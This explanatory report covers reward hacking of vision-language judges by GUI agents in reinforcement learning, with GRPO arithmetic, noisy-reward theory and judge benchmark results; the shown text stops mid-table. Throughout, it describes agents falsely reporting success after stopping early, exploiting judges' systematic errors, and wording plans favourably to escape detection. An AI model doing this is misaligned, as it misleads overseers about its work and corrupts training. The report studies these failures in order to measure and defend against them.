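# Reward hacking of model judges by GUI agents in reinforcement learning

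## How a GUI agent is trained on a model's verdict

A GUI agent is a program that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and text fields that a person would use. It takes in a screenshot, responds with a click, keystrokes or a scroll, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it stops. It runs on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Developers usually train the model to imitate some demonstrations, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the typical reward as a single bit given at the end of an attempt of 50 to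 200 steps, 1 if the task was completed and 0 otherwise.

In many projects, a second vision-language model awards that bit after judging a record of the attempt. During training, an agent can learn to get a favorable verdict without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with ordinary mistakes by the agent or the second model, so this report uses fixed terms. The policy is the model in training. A run is one attempt at a task from start to stop, including its screenshots, actions and text (papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or episode). The judge is the vision-language model whose verdict on a run serves as the reward.

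### One task from start to finish

A GUI agent might be told to turn on the out-of-office reply in a mail account and save the change. The settings page has a switch for the reply near the top and a Save button at the bottom. Flipping the switch changes only the page, and the server keeps the old setting until someone clicks Save.

The policy receives the instruction and a screenshot of the inbox. It produces brief reasoning and an action, such as clicking the settings icon, and the browser returns a new screenshot. The policy continues this way, clicking the switch, scrolling to the bottom of the page, and clicking Save. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) writes such a run as τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T, s_T₊₁), where each s is a screenshot, each a is an action, and s_T₊₁ is the screenshot taken after the final action. The judge maps the instruction and τ to 0 or 1.

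The policy ends the run with a "done" message, which is also its answer to the user, for instance that the out-of-office reply is now on and saved. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop of this kind for live websites, in which the "done" message is the only way to end a run successfully. A run that exhausts its step limit scores zero without reaching the judge, so the policy has a chance of a reward only if it stops and makes a claim before then.

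The judge reads the instruction, the final answer, three recent screenshots, and a written history of the actions with the browser's feedback on each. For the mail task, it would get the instruction about the out-of-office reply, the policy's statement that the change is saved, screenshots of the settings page, and a list of clicks and scrolls. Under the prompt that Yang and colleagues use, the judge first explains its reasoning and then returns SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. It must trust the screenshots wherever the history or the answer contradicts them, but it may still accept a statement in the answer that no screenshot confirms if the statement is consistent with the rest of the record.

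Yang and colleagues print one case in full, in which the task was to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The policy filtered a directory by rating and named a dentist 0.2 miles away, but the directory had been searching around Quincy, Washington. The screenshots showed this, and the judge returned NOT SUCCESS.

Screenshots often do not show whether a task has succeeded. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that sees only recorded screenshots may not see the contents of a saved file, and cannot confirm transient state such as unsaved edits. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that even human evaluators struggle with some tasks when the decisive change is in system state that the screen does not display. In the mail task, for example, the site might show a "settings saved" banner for two seconds and then remove it. The page with the switch on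 then looks the same whether or not the server has stored the change, and only the action history separates the two cases. Some judges do not receive that history. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) receives only the instruction and the final screenshot.

### Why developers use judges

The alternative is a checker, a hand-written program that inspects the state of the machine or app. For the mail task, it would read the stored setting from the server and compare it with the instruction, which is a far better test than looking at a picture of the page. But someone has to write a new checker for each task. WebArena, a benchmark of self-contained imitation websites, has a separate handwritten test case for each of its 812 tasks. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital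 Agents*, argue that such handcrafting limits how well a training environment can reflect the diversity of real software. Sumyk and Kosovan note that desktop programs rarely expose a machine-readable sign that a task is complete. On a live website the developer cannot query the database, and for an open-ended request there may be no fixed rule to write down. Letting the policy grade itself would avoid the labour, but it would be grading with the same perception and reasoning that the training is meant to fix. Human grading is also impractical at this scale, since a typical training run in *OpenWebRL* needs 43,200 calls to the judge. Yang and colleagues put the cost of those calls at about $545 with a commercial model.

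In 2024, Pan and colleagues showed that general-purpose models could judge the runs of web and phone agents, and they used the verdicts to choose runs for imitation and to guide an agent's retries. DigiRL, a 2024 system for Android phones, used a model's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, training first on stored runs and then on fresh ones.

### From verdict to update

A few lines of code turn the judge's text into a number. The parser in *OpenWebRL* checks for NOT SUCCESS before SUCCESS, since the first phrase contains the second, and it scores an unreadable verdict as 0. A run earns 1 only if the judge accepts it and the policy followed the required output format. A run that breaks off after repeated format errors earns −1.

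The most common way to learn from these numbers in recent GUI work is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method that first appeared in the *DeepSeekMath* paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each run against the others in its group. For run i with reward R_i, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G + \epsilon}$$

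where μ_G is the mean reward of the group, σ_G is its standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage means that the run did better than the group's average, a negative one that it did worse, as *OR Else* (2026) puts it. The exact size depends on the convention for the standard deviation. With groups of five, rewards of 0 and 1, and a standard deviation that divides by the group size, the possible values are these:

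| Runs accepted, out of five | Advantage of an accepted run | Advantage of a rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

The update then makes everything the policy wrote in a run more probable if the run's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In *OpenWebRL* every token in every turn of a run gets the same advantage, so the probabilities of the click on the switch, the scroll and the closing sentence are all pushed in the same direction, and the signal doesn't identify which step led to the verdict. To keep one batch from changing the policy too far, the algorithm compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a band, here 0.8 to 1.28. Then the policy produces new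 runs and the cycle repeats, 90 times in the main experiment that Yang and colleagues describe. The judge is often a frozen judge, meaning that its weights and prompt stay fixed throughout. Wang and colleagues, for example, train a judge, then freeze it and use its verdicts as 0/1 rewards for GRPO.

When all five runs get the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Yang and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until they have 48 groups with mixed rewards. This filter removes trivial tasks, tasks too hard for the policy, and tasks on which the website failed. It also made their training more stable, because without it the number of useful groups varied between batches.

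A judge's error can also make the filter keep a group it would otherwise drop. Suppose the policy cannot yet do the mail task and all five runs fail. If the judge rejects all five, every reward is zero and the filter drops the group. If the judge accepts one by mistake, the rewards vary, so the group stays in and the accepted failure receives an advantage of +2.00, the largest positive value in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the general pattern behind this value, which is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all runs in a group have the same outcome. If the judge wrongly accepts all five, the rewards are equal again and the group causes no update.

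### False successes and reward hacking

A false success is a failed run that the judge accepts as completed. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. Even when this rate is low, false successes can make up a large share of the rewarded runs if the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a policy fails 90 of 100 runs, and the judge accepts 9 of the failures and all 10 successes. The false-positive rate is 10%, but 9 of the 19 rewarded runs, nearly half, are false successes.

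Judges also reject some successful runs. Sumyk and Kosovan consider accepting failed runs the more harmful error in reinforcement learning because it reinforces incorrect behaviour, whereas rejecting successful runs mainly makes rewards rarer and learning slower. A judge is lenient if it accepts failed runs more often than it rejects successful ones.

Reward hacking is a learned change in the policy's behaviour that raises the judge's reward without a matching rise in real task success. Hu and colleagues describe policies that "optimize the evaluator rather than the task". The mail task shows how reward hacking differs from two kinds of ordinary error.

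Suppose the policy flips the switch, never finds the Save button, and reports exactly that. The judge sees the switch in the "on" position in the last screenshot and accepts the run. The run failed, and the mistake is the judge's. Agents also fail this way when no judge is rewarding them. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind users, describes an agent that was supposed to save a Word file as a PDF. It reached the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. How often a judge accepts such runs is a property of the judge, so a researcher can measure it on old recordings without training an agent.

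A policy can also claim success falsely because it has misread its own situation, regardless of what the judge decides. For example, it may aim at Save, miss the button by a few pixels, and announce that the change is saved without looking again. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, calls this illusory completion. Two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, made most of their false claims of success without first taking another observation (69.7% and 92.1%, respectively). The failure was often visible in the final frames the agents already had, and a fresh judge given only those frames could recognise 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. An agent's false claim can therefore fail to convince a judge, and the claim alone is not evidence that a judge's reward produced it.

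*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents that act in simulated physical spaces, found reports of success from runs that had made no progress. The agent may have misjudged the state of the task, or it may use the report as a default way to exit, and its behaviour does not show which.

False successes count as reward hacking only if training has made them more frequent by rewarding them. Suppose that at the start of training, 5 in 100 runs on tasks like this one flip the switch, skip Save and report success. The judge accepts most of them, so they receive positive advantages. After some weeks of updates, 40 in 100 runs do the same, while the share of settings actually saved has not changed. Any one of those 40 recordings could pass for an honest mistake from the first day. A single transcript therefore cannot establish reward hacking, because it does not show how frequent the behavior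 has become or why. A rising count of false successes is not conclusive either, since a policy that is improving will reach the right page more often and fail later, in ways that are harder to see.

The policy doesn't have to intend any of this, because the advantage formula includes rewards but not aims or beliefs. If runs that skip the last check get as many favourable verdicts as runs that make it, and have fewer steps in which something can go wrong, training can favour skipping the check. The policy may then misread the screen more often than it did before, and all its false reports may look like honest mistakes in the recording.

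## Theory of when a judge's errors can be learned

Whether training favours skipping the last check depends on how a judge's mistakes are spread over failed runs. The simplest assumption is that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on any failed run. Sumyk and Kosovan use this assumption to correct the judge's rewards.

### A judge with fixed error rates

Let r* be the true outcome of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let r̃ be the judge's verdict. Two numbers describe the judge:

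$$e_+ = \Pr(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1), \qquad e_- = \Pr(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0)$$

The first is the false-negative rate, the share of successful runs that the judge rejects. The second is the false-positive rate. A successful run earns 1 − e₊ on average and a failed run earns e₋, and one expression covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\, r^*$$

Sumyk and Kosovan call the factor in brackets D. Solving for r* gives their corrected reward:

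$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{D}, \qquad D = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

If both error rates are 10%, D is 0.8, so an accepted run earns 1.125 and a rejected run earns −0.125. A failed run then earns 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 on average, which is its true reward.

Even without the correction, the judge ranks policies correctly on average as long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1, which makes D positive. A policy that succeeds in a share s of its runs has an expected judged reward of e₋ + Ds, so the expected rewards of two policies with success rates s₁ and s₂ differ by D(s₁ − s₂). If D is 0.8, a ten-point lead in success rate becomes an eight-point lead in expected reward. If D is zero, the verdicts carry no information about success, and if D is negative, the worse policy gets the higher expected reward.

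A policy cannot exploit errors of this kind, because every failed run has the same chance of acceptance whatever is on the screen. The policy can raise its expected reward only by succeeding more often. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a more general result from Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, apart from trivial cases, a substitute reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Fixed error rates with a positive D meet that condition, as does a judge that adds the same bonus to every score, an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

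Fixed-rate errors do slow learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat GRPO training as a competition between good and bad ways of answering a prompt. If p is the probability of a bad answer, η the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplest case p changes over time as

$$\dot p = -\eta\, \frac{D}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

When D is positive, p falls towards zero, and a smaller D mainly slows the fall. At D = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues also trained a model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when D was positive and fell when it was negative.

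Real training stops long before the limit the equation describes, so slower learning can still mean a worse policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors in language-model training, reports scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments at D = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Milder noise reduces performance less. In a single-seed sweep on programming tasks, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak reward of 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that GRPO reached an average accuracy of 48.4% on mathematics benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

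D is the same in the last two cases, yet the false positives do more harm, and the formula of Rad and colleagues may explain why. In the formula, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by D/σ. False positives raise σ most on hard tasks, where nearly all rewards would otherwise be zero. For a task with a 5% success rate, D/σ is about 4.3 with 10% false negatives and about 2.6 with 10% false positives.

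### Corrected rewards in GUI training

Sumyk and Kosovan tested their correction on UI-TARS, an open model for operating computers. They wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 tasks in all. They used two thirds of the tasks for training and the rest to estimate e₊ and e₋ for each operating system by comparing the judge's verdicts with true success labels. The judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares a reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

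They measured the results on three benchmarks of computer tasks, one for each system. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| One model per system, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
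| One model per system, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

With one model per system, models trained on corrected rewards score on average 12.6 points higher than the untrained model and 5.1 points higher than models trained on raw verdicts. With one model for all systems, the advantage over raw verdicts is only 1.6 points. In Sumyk and Kosovan's table, training on raw verdicts raised performance on OSWorld by at least ten points, although they write that it slightly harmed performance there.

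It is unclear why the correction helps. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by another, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change does not affect policy-gradient methods in expectation. Under GRPO it would have almost no effect, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes both constants. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers therefore apply noise corrections after this step. In PPO, dividing by D enlarges the rewards, which may simply make the updates larger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier correction for noisy rewards as effectively a change in learning rate. The table also has no error bars, so some of the 5.1 points could be due to chance.

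The correction also depends on error rates measured before training. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that these may shift as the policy improves and reaches different screens. This can happen without reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. A developer can re-estimate the rates during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), on which Sumyk and Kosovan build, does this for false negatives by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a second model. But a new estimate is an average over all failed runs, and the policy may learn to produce the kinds of failure that the judge accepts more often.

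### When a judge-pleasing failure pays

A frozen judge that uses no random sampling gives the same recording the same verdict every time. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it may be accepting one kind of failure every time and rejecting all the others. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it does not depend on the task or the output once the true outcome is fixed, and systematic if it does. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors.

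Suppose a policy attempts the mail task from the previous section honestly and succeeds 30% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of successful runs and 10% of ordinary failures. (These numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements.) Honest attempts then earn

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

The policy could instead flip the switch, skip the Save button and report that the change is saved. This always fails, but suppose the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Training would then favour it, because a policy that always did this would raise its average judged reward from 0.34 to 0.60, even though its true success rate would fall from 30% to zero.

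In general, a behaviour that always fails pays better than honest attempts if the judge accepts it at a rate a such that

$$a > e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\, s$$

where s is the success rate of honest attempts and the error rates are those for honest attempts. The right-hand side is the expected reward from the fixed-rate model, which now serves as the break-even point. With both error rates at 10%, it takes these values:

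| Success rate of honest attempts | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

Hard tasks therefore favour hacking. When honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, a trick gets more reward on average than they do if the judge accepts it 15% of the time, only slightly more often than it accepts an ordinary failure. The trick with an average reward of 0.60 loses its advantage once honest attempts succeed more than 62.5% of the time, so a policy that becomes competent quickly may never have a reason to adopt it. Difficulty can also hinder hacking, because a policy that cannot reach the right page cannot leave a convincing screen there.

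*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in robotics. A vision-language model rewarded a policy on the Assemble-Nut task, and the predicted reward rose during training although the policy never completed the task. When the honest success rate is zero, the break-even point equals the false-positive rate for ordinary failures.

A step limit that scores unfinished runs as zero, as in *OpenWebRL*, lowers the break-even point further. If half of the honest failures in the mail example run out of steps, honest attempts earn a reward of 0.305 on average instead of 0.34, while the limit doesn't reduce the reward for a run that stops early and claims success.

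A behaviour can earn more reward through the judge's errors without failing every time. Suppose the policy stops checking its work before it reports. Its success rate drops from 30% to 25%, but its failures look slightly more finished, so the judge accepts 20% of them instead of 10%. If the judge still accepts 90% of successes, the reward rises from 0.34 to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. It would rise even if the judge accepted only 16% of failures. The policy would still complete many tasks, and its recordings would contain nothing as obvious as a task it never tried to finish.

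This problem can be hard to see in the judge's overall error rates. If the skipped-Save trick makes up 1% of failures before training, it raises the measured false-positive rate from 10% to just 10.5%. The correction doesn't remove the incentive either. With e₋ and D fixed at their original values, the trick gets an average corrected reward of (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.625, as if it succeeded 62.5% of the time, while honest attempts get their true 0.30. Even after the trick has become dominant and the false-positive rate is 60%, D is still positive, at 0.3, if the judge continues to reject 10% of successes. A positive D guarantees the right ranking only when every kind of failure has the same chance of acceptance.

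### What GRPO does with a false success

GRPO turns these differences in acceptance into advantages within a group. Take eight failed runs of one task, of which the judge accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation, dividing by the group size, is about 0.331. The accepted failure gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65$$

and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. In a group of N runs with a single accepted run, the value is √(N − 1), so the group of five in the previous section gave +2.00. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and the accepted failure then gets +0.875.

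The filter from the previous section would discard a group of eight rejected runs, but the one false success keeps this group in the batch. If a judge accepts each failure independently with a probability of 10%, then on a task the policy never solves, about 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one accepted run, and all positive advantages in those groups would go to failures.

If the judge's errors are random, these advantages average out. The +2.65 goes to one kind of failure in one group and another kind in the next, so over many groups no kind is favored over the others. If the judge accepts one kind more often, the advantages add up. Suppose one of the eight failures is a skipped Save, which the judge has a 60% chance of accepting, and the other seven have a 10% chance each. Averaged over the possible verdicts, the skipped Save gets an advantage of about +1.16 and each of the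 others about −0.17. The update makes the skipped Save more probable, so it appears in more groups, where it again gets a higher average advantage than the other failures. This slows once most runs skip Save.

The 57% figure depends on errors being independent within a group, which is doubtful. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier noise models rely on the same assumption. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures of a rule-based answer checker across eight attempts at the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain some of this. GUI runs of one task often end on similar screens, so a judge that misreads one may misread several. Correlated errors leave fewer groups with mixed rewards, but the policy can still learn a trick that only some of its runs use.

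### Overoptimization of reward models

Researchers studied a related problem before they used vision-language judges to train GUI agents. In training from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimizes such a score too hard. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

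The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, they measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the original one. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

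The first formula is for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further optimization lowers the gold score. Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

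Gao and colleagues considered whether random noise could explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. The gold score then rises less than the proxy score but never falls. Since they observed a fall, the proxy's errors could not all be noise of this kind. The result for fixed error rates is similar, in that noise shrinks the differences between policies without reversing their order.

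An example with three possible answers, from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how a rare answer can produce the fall:

| Answer | Initial probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look sound in a test on ordinary output. An optimizer then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × proxy score) and rescales, where β is the strength of optimization. This is the exact solution for maximizing the score with a penalty on KL divergence. Average true quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at β = 30, because the good answer displaces the mediocre one. At β = 160, the trick is as common as the good answer and average quality has fallen to 0.65. It approaches 0.40 as β increases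 further.

Aouad and colleagues later asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original policy brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew with √(log M) as predicted, and the pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. More data therefore helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training to future work.

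These formulas do not carry over directly to GUI judges, because a prompted vision-language model has no comparable M and returns a yes or no instead of a graded score. The curves also do not show where a GUI policy's true success will peak, so finding that point requires a second measurement of success during training.

### Whether the policy finds the behaviour

The break-even condition compares two behaviours that the policy already produces, so it does not show whether a policy will start producing the better-rewarded one. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with zero initial probability stays at zero, because training can only reweight what the policy already does.

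Very rare behaviours may never appear either. A typical *OpenWebRL* training run has 43,200 judged attempts. A trick that appears in one attempt in 10,000 would occur about four times in such a run if its probability did not change. A trick that appears in one attempt in a million would have about a 4% chance of occurring at all. A trick that occurs only once may also go unrewarded, because the judge may happen to reject that attempt.

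In a neural network, an update that makes one behaviour more probable also changes the probability of similar ones, whereas these equations treat each behaviour separately. A policy rewarded for checking its work briefly may therefore drift towards not checking at all. A policy can reach a trick through milder behaviours that each earn slightly more reward than the last.

Egashira and colleagues propose two quantities for predicting how training will affect a false-positive pattern. The first is how often the pattern appears at the start of training. The second, the conditional advantage, is the average advantage of outputs containing the pattern when an error-free checker assigns the rewards. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than the rest. Their experiments on arithmetic problems suggest that both quantities matter, and that a rare pattern with a negative conditional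 advantage tends to disappear before it does harm. Gupta and Joshi write that no theory yet describes how exploitable errors develop during training with group-based methods such as GRPO.

Some GUI behaviours are easy for a policy to discover. Agents already claim success falsely without any judge rewarding them, so a policy can start training with this behaviour in well above one run in 10,000. A trick that depends on a quirk of one judge, such as a phrase in the final answer that raises this judge's score, may start out far rarer.

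## Tests of judges on recorded runs

How much a policy could gain from a judge's errors depends on how often the judge accepts failed runs and which kinds of failure it accepts most. Researchers measure both by comparing a judge's verdicts on recorded runs with human labels. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 judges and 1,019 runs, which they describe as the broadest test of its kind.

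### The OSReward benchmark

Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and about 800 passed checks by other annotators. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted them on live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, in runs of up to 100 steps. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by a blocked website or a frozen machine. Three annotators independently labelled each of the remaining 1,128 runs after reviewing every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined the others together, and the team dropped 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

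Under one labelling rule, an agent fails if it answers a question without finding the answer on the screen, even if the answer is correct. A user might be less strict. The judges' prompt contains the same rule, so a judge that accepts such an answer has not followed its instructions.

Each judge received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the agent's reasoning and actions from every step. It could not open files or inspect the machine. The prompt included a warning that the history might contain false claims of success and that listed actions might not have taken effect.

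Sun and colleagues report the share of failed runs that each judge catches and the share of successful runs that it accepts. Subtracting each share from 100% gives the error rates below for eight of the 27 judges. The last column covers a hard subset of 284 runs.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | False-positive rate (%) | False-negative rate (%) | False-positive rate, hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
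| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.1 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 31.0 | 3.2 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 | 40.1 | 0.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0 | 45.1 | 0.9 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 53.7 | 0.2 | 98.5 |

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, falls just short of the 90% accuracy that Sun and colleagues treat as a working minimum for training. The three Qwen3-VL judges accept almost every successful run but catch only 59.9%, 54.9% and 46.3% of the failures. The version with 235 billion parameters accepts more failures than the one with 8 billion, so size does not explain the missed failures.

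The Qwen figures matter because developers use small Qwen models as judges in training, partly to save money. Sumyk and Kosovan's judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, is from an earlier generation of the family. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, and they trained a cheaper judge, OS-Shepherd, partly to avoid that cost. In the earlier example of a policy that fails 90 of 100 runs, Qwen3-VL-8B would accept about 36 of the failures instead of 9, and more than three quarters of the rewarded runs would be false successes.

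The hard subset consists mostly of runs on which the annotators disagreed, and 70% of its runs are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 is again the most accurate judge, at 69.7%, and the average judge scores 52%. A judge that rejected every run would be equally accurate but would miss every success, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 is right on about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. Some drop in accuracy was inevitable because the subset was chosen for difficulty.

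The subset is still relevant to training, because optimization can change which kinds of failure a policy produces. Suppose a policy could reliably produce failures like those in the hard subset. By the break-even rule from the previous section, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, these failures would earn more reward than honest attempts unless honest attempts succeeded at least 87% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.8, the threshold would be 24%. These figures are rough, because the rates average over many tasks and agents, and a policy may be unable to produce such failures on demand.

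### The failures that judges accept

Across all 27 judges combined, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one. The benchmark contains about 1.3 failures for every success, so the rate of wrong acceptance is about 2.3 times the rate of wrong rejection. For the strongest judges, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections about two to one.

A few judges mistakenly reject many successful runs. GPT-5.2 has the lowest false-positive rate in the table but rejects more than a quarter of the successful runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the WebVoyager judge, a widely used prompt for judging web runs. Switching its model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the false-positive rate from 45% to 10% on one set of runs but raised the false-negative rate from 24% to 44%. D, from the previous section, rose from 0.31 to 0.46. The new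 judge's verdicts are more informative about success, but a policy that rarely succeeds would lose the reward for nearly half of its successes.

Sun and colleagues used a vision-language model to sort the wrong verdicts by type, then had people check its work. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that had ended before reaching the goal, typically relying on the agent's claim that it had finished. This was the most common error for every judge, accounting for at least 48% of each one's mistakes. Judges also accepted runs in which the agent acted on the wrong target, and runs in which something went wrong midway but didn't show in the final screens or closing text.

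Of these, the incomplete run is the easiest for a policy to learn, because the policy only has to stop sooner and report success. In one published case, a task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appeared in the terminal, but judges accepted the run because of the agent's account of its work. In another, the agent presented a 2017 documentary as recently popular without any evidence of its popularity.

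Other accepted failures look more like mistakes caused by a lack of skill. One agent reached the right page of financial statistics but misread the number. Another saved a spreadsheet whose formula returned zero, although the source data were clearly nonzero. Misreading a number saves a policy no time, but the policy could still learn to skip the check that would have caught the mistake.

Phone agents produce similar errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists three kinds of failure that judges accept: a screen that merely resembles the target, a partly completed task, and a missed constraint such as "nearest" or "cheapest". An agent that ignores "cheapest" can also save work by taking the first result instead of comparing prices.

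On the hard subset, judges have the most trouble with failures that depend on reading the screen, such as an overlooked error message, followed by misdirected clicks and keystrokes. They catch planning mistakes more often because the agent's text tends to reveal them. They might catch fewer of these mistakes if a policy wrote less about its plans or described them more favourably.

Long runs may also be harder to judge. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's checkers, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% for runs longer than 16 steps. In 88% of all disagreements, the judge had accepted a run that the checker rejected. Some of these acceptances were probably correct. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, two people reviewed the runs that OSWorld's checkers had rejected and found that some had succeeded. Among the runs accepted by a judge that read screenshots and action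 history, 75.6% were successes by the checkers' labels and 87.7% by the corrected labels.

### Evidence from text and screenshots

Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the judges' input at a time to find out what affects the verdicts. They also counted how many individual verdicts flipped, because accuracy alone does not show the full effect.

| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts flipped |
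|---|---|---|
| Three last screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of five | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

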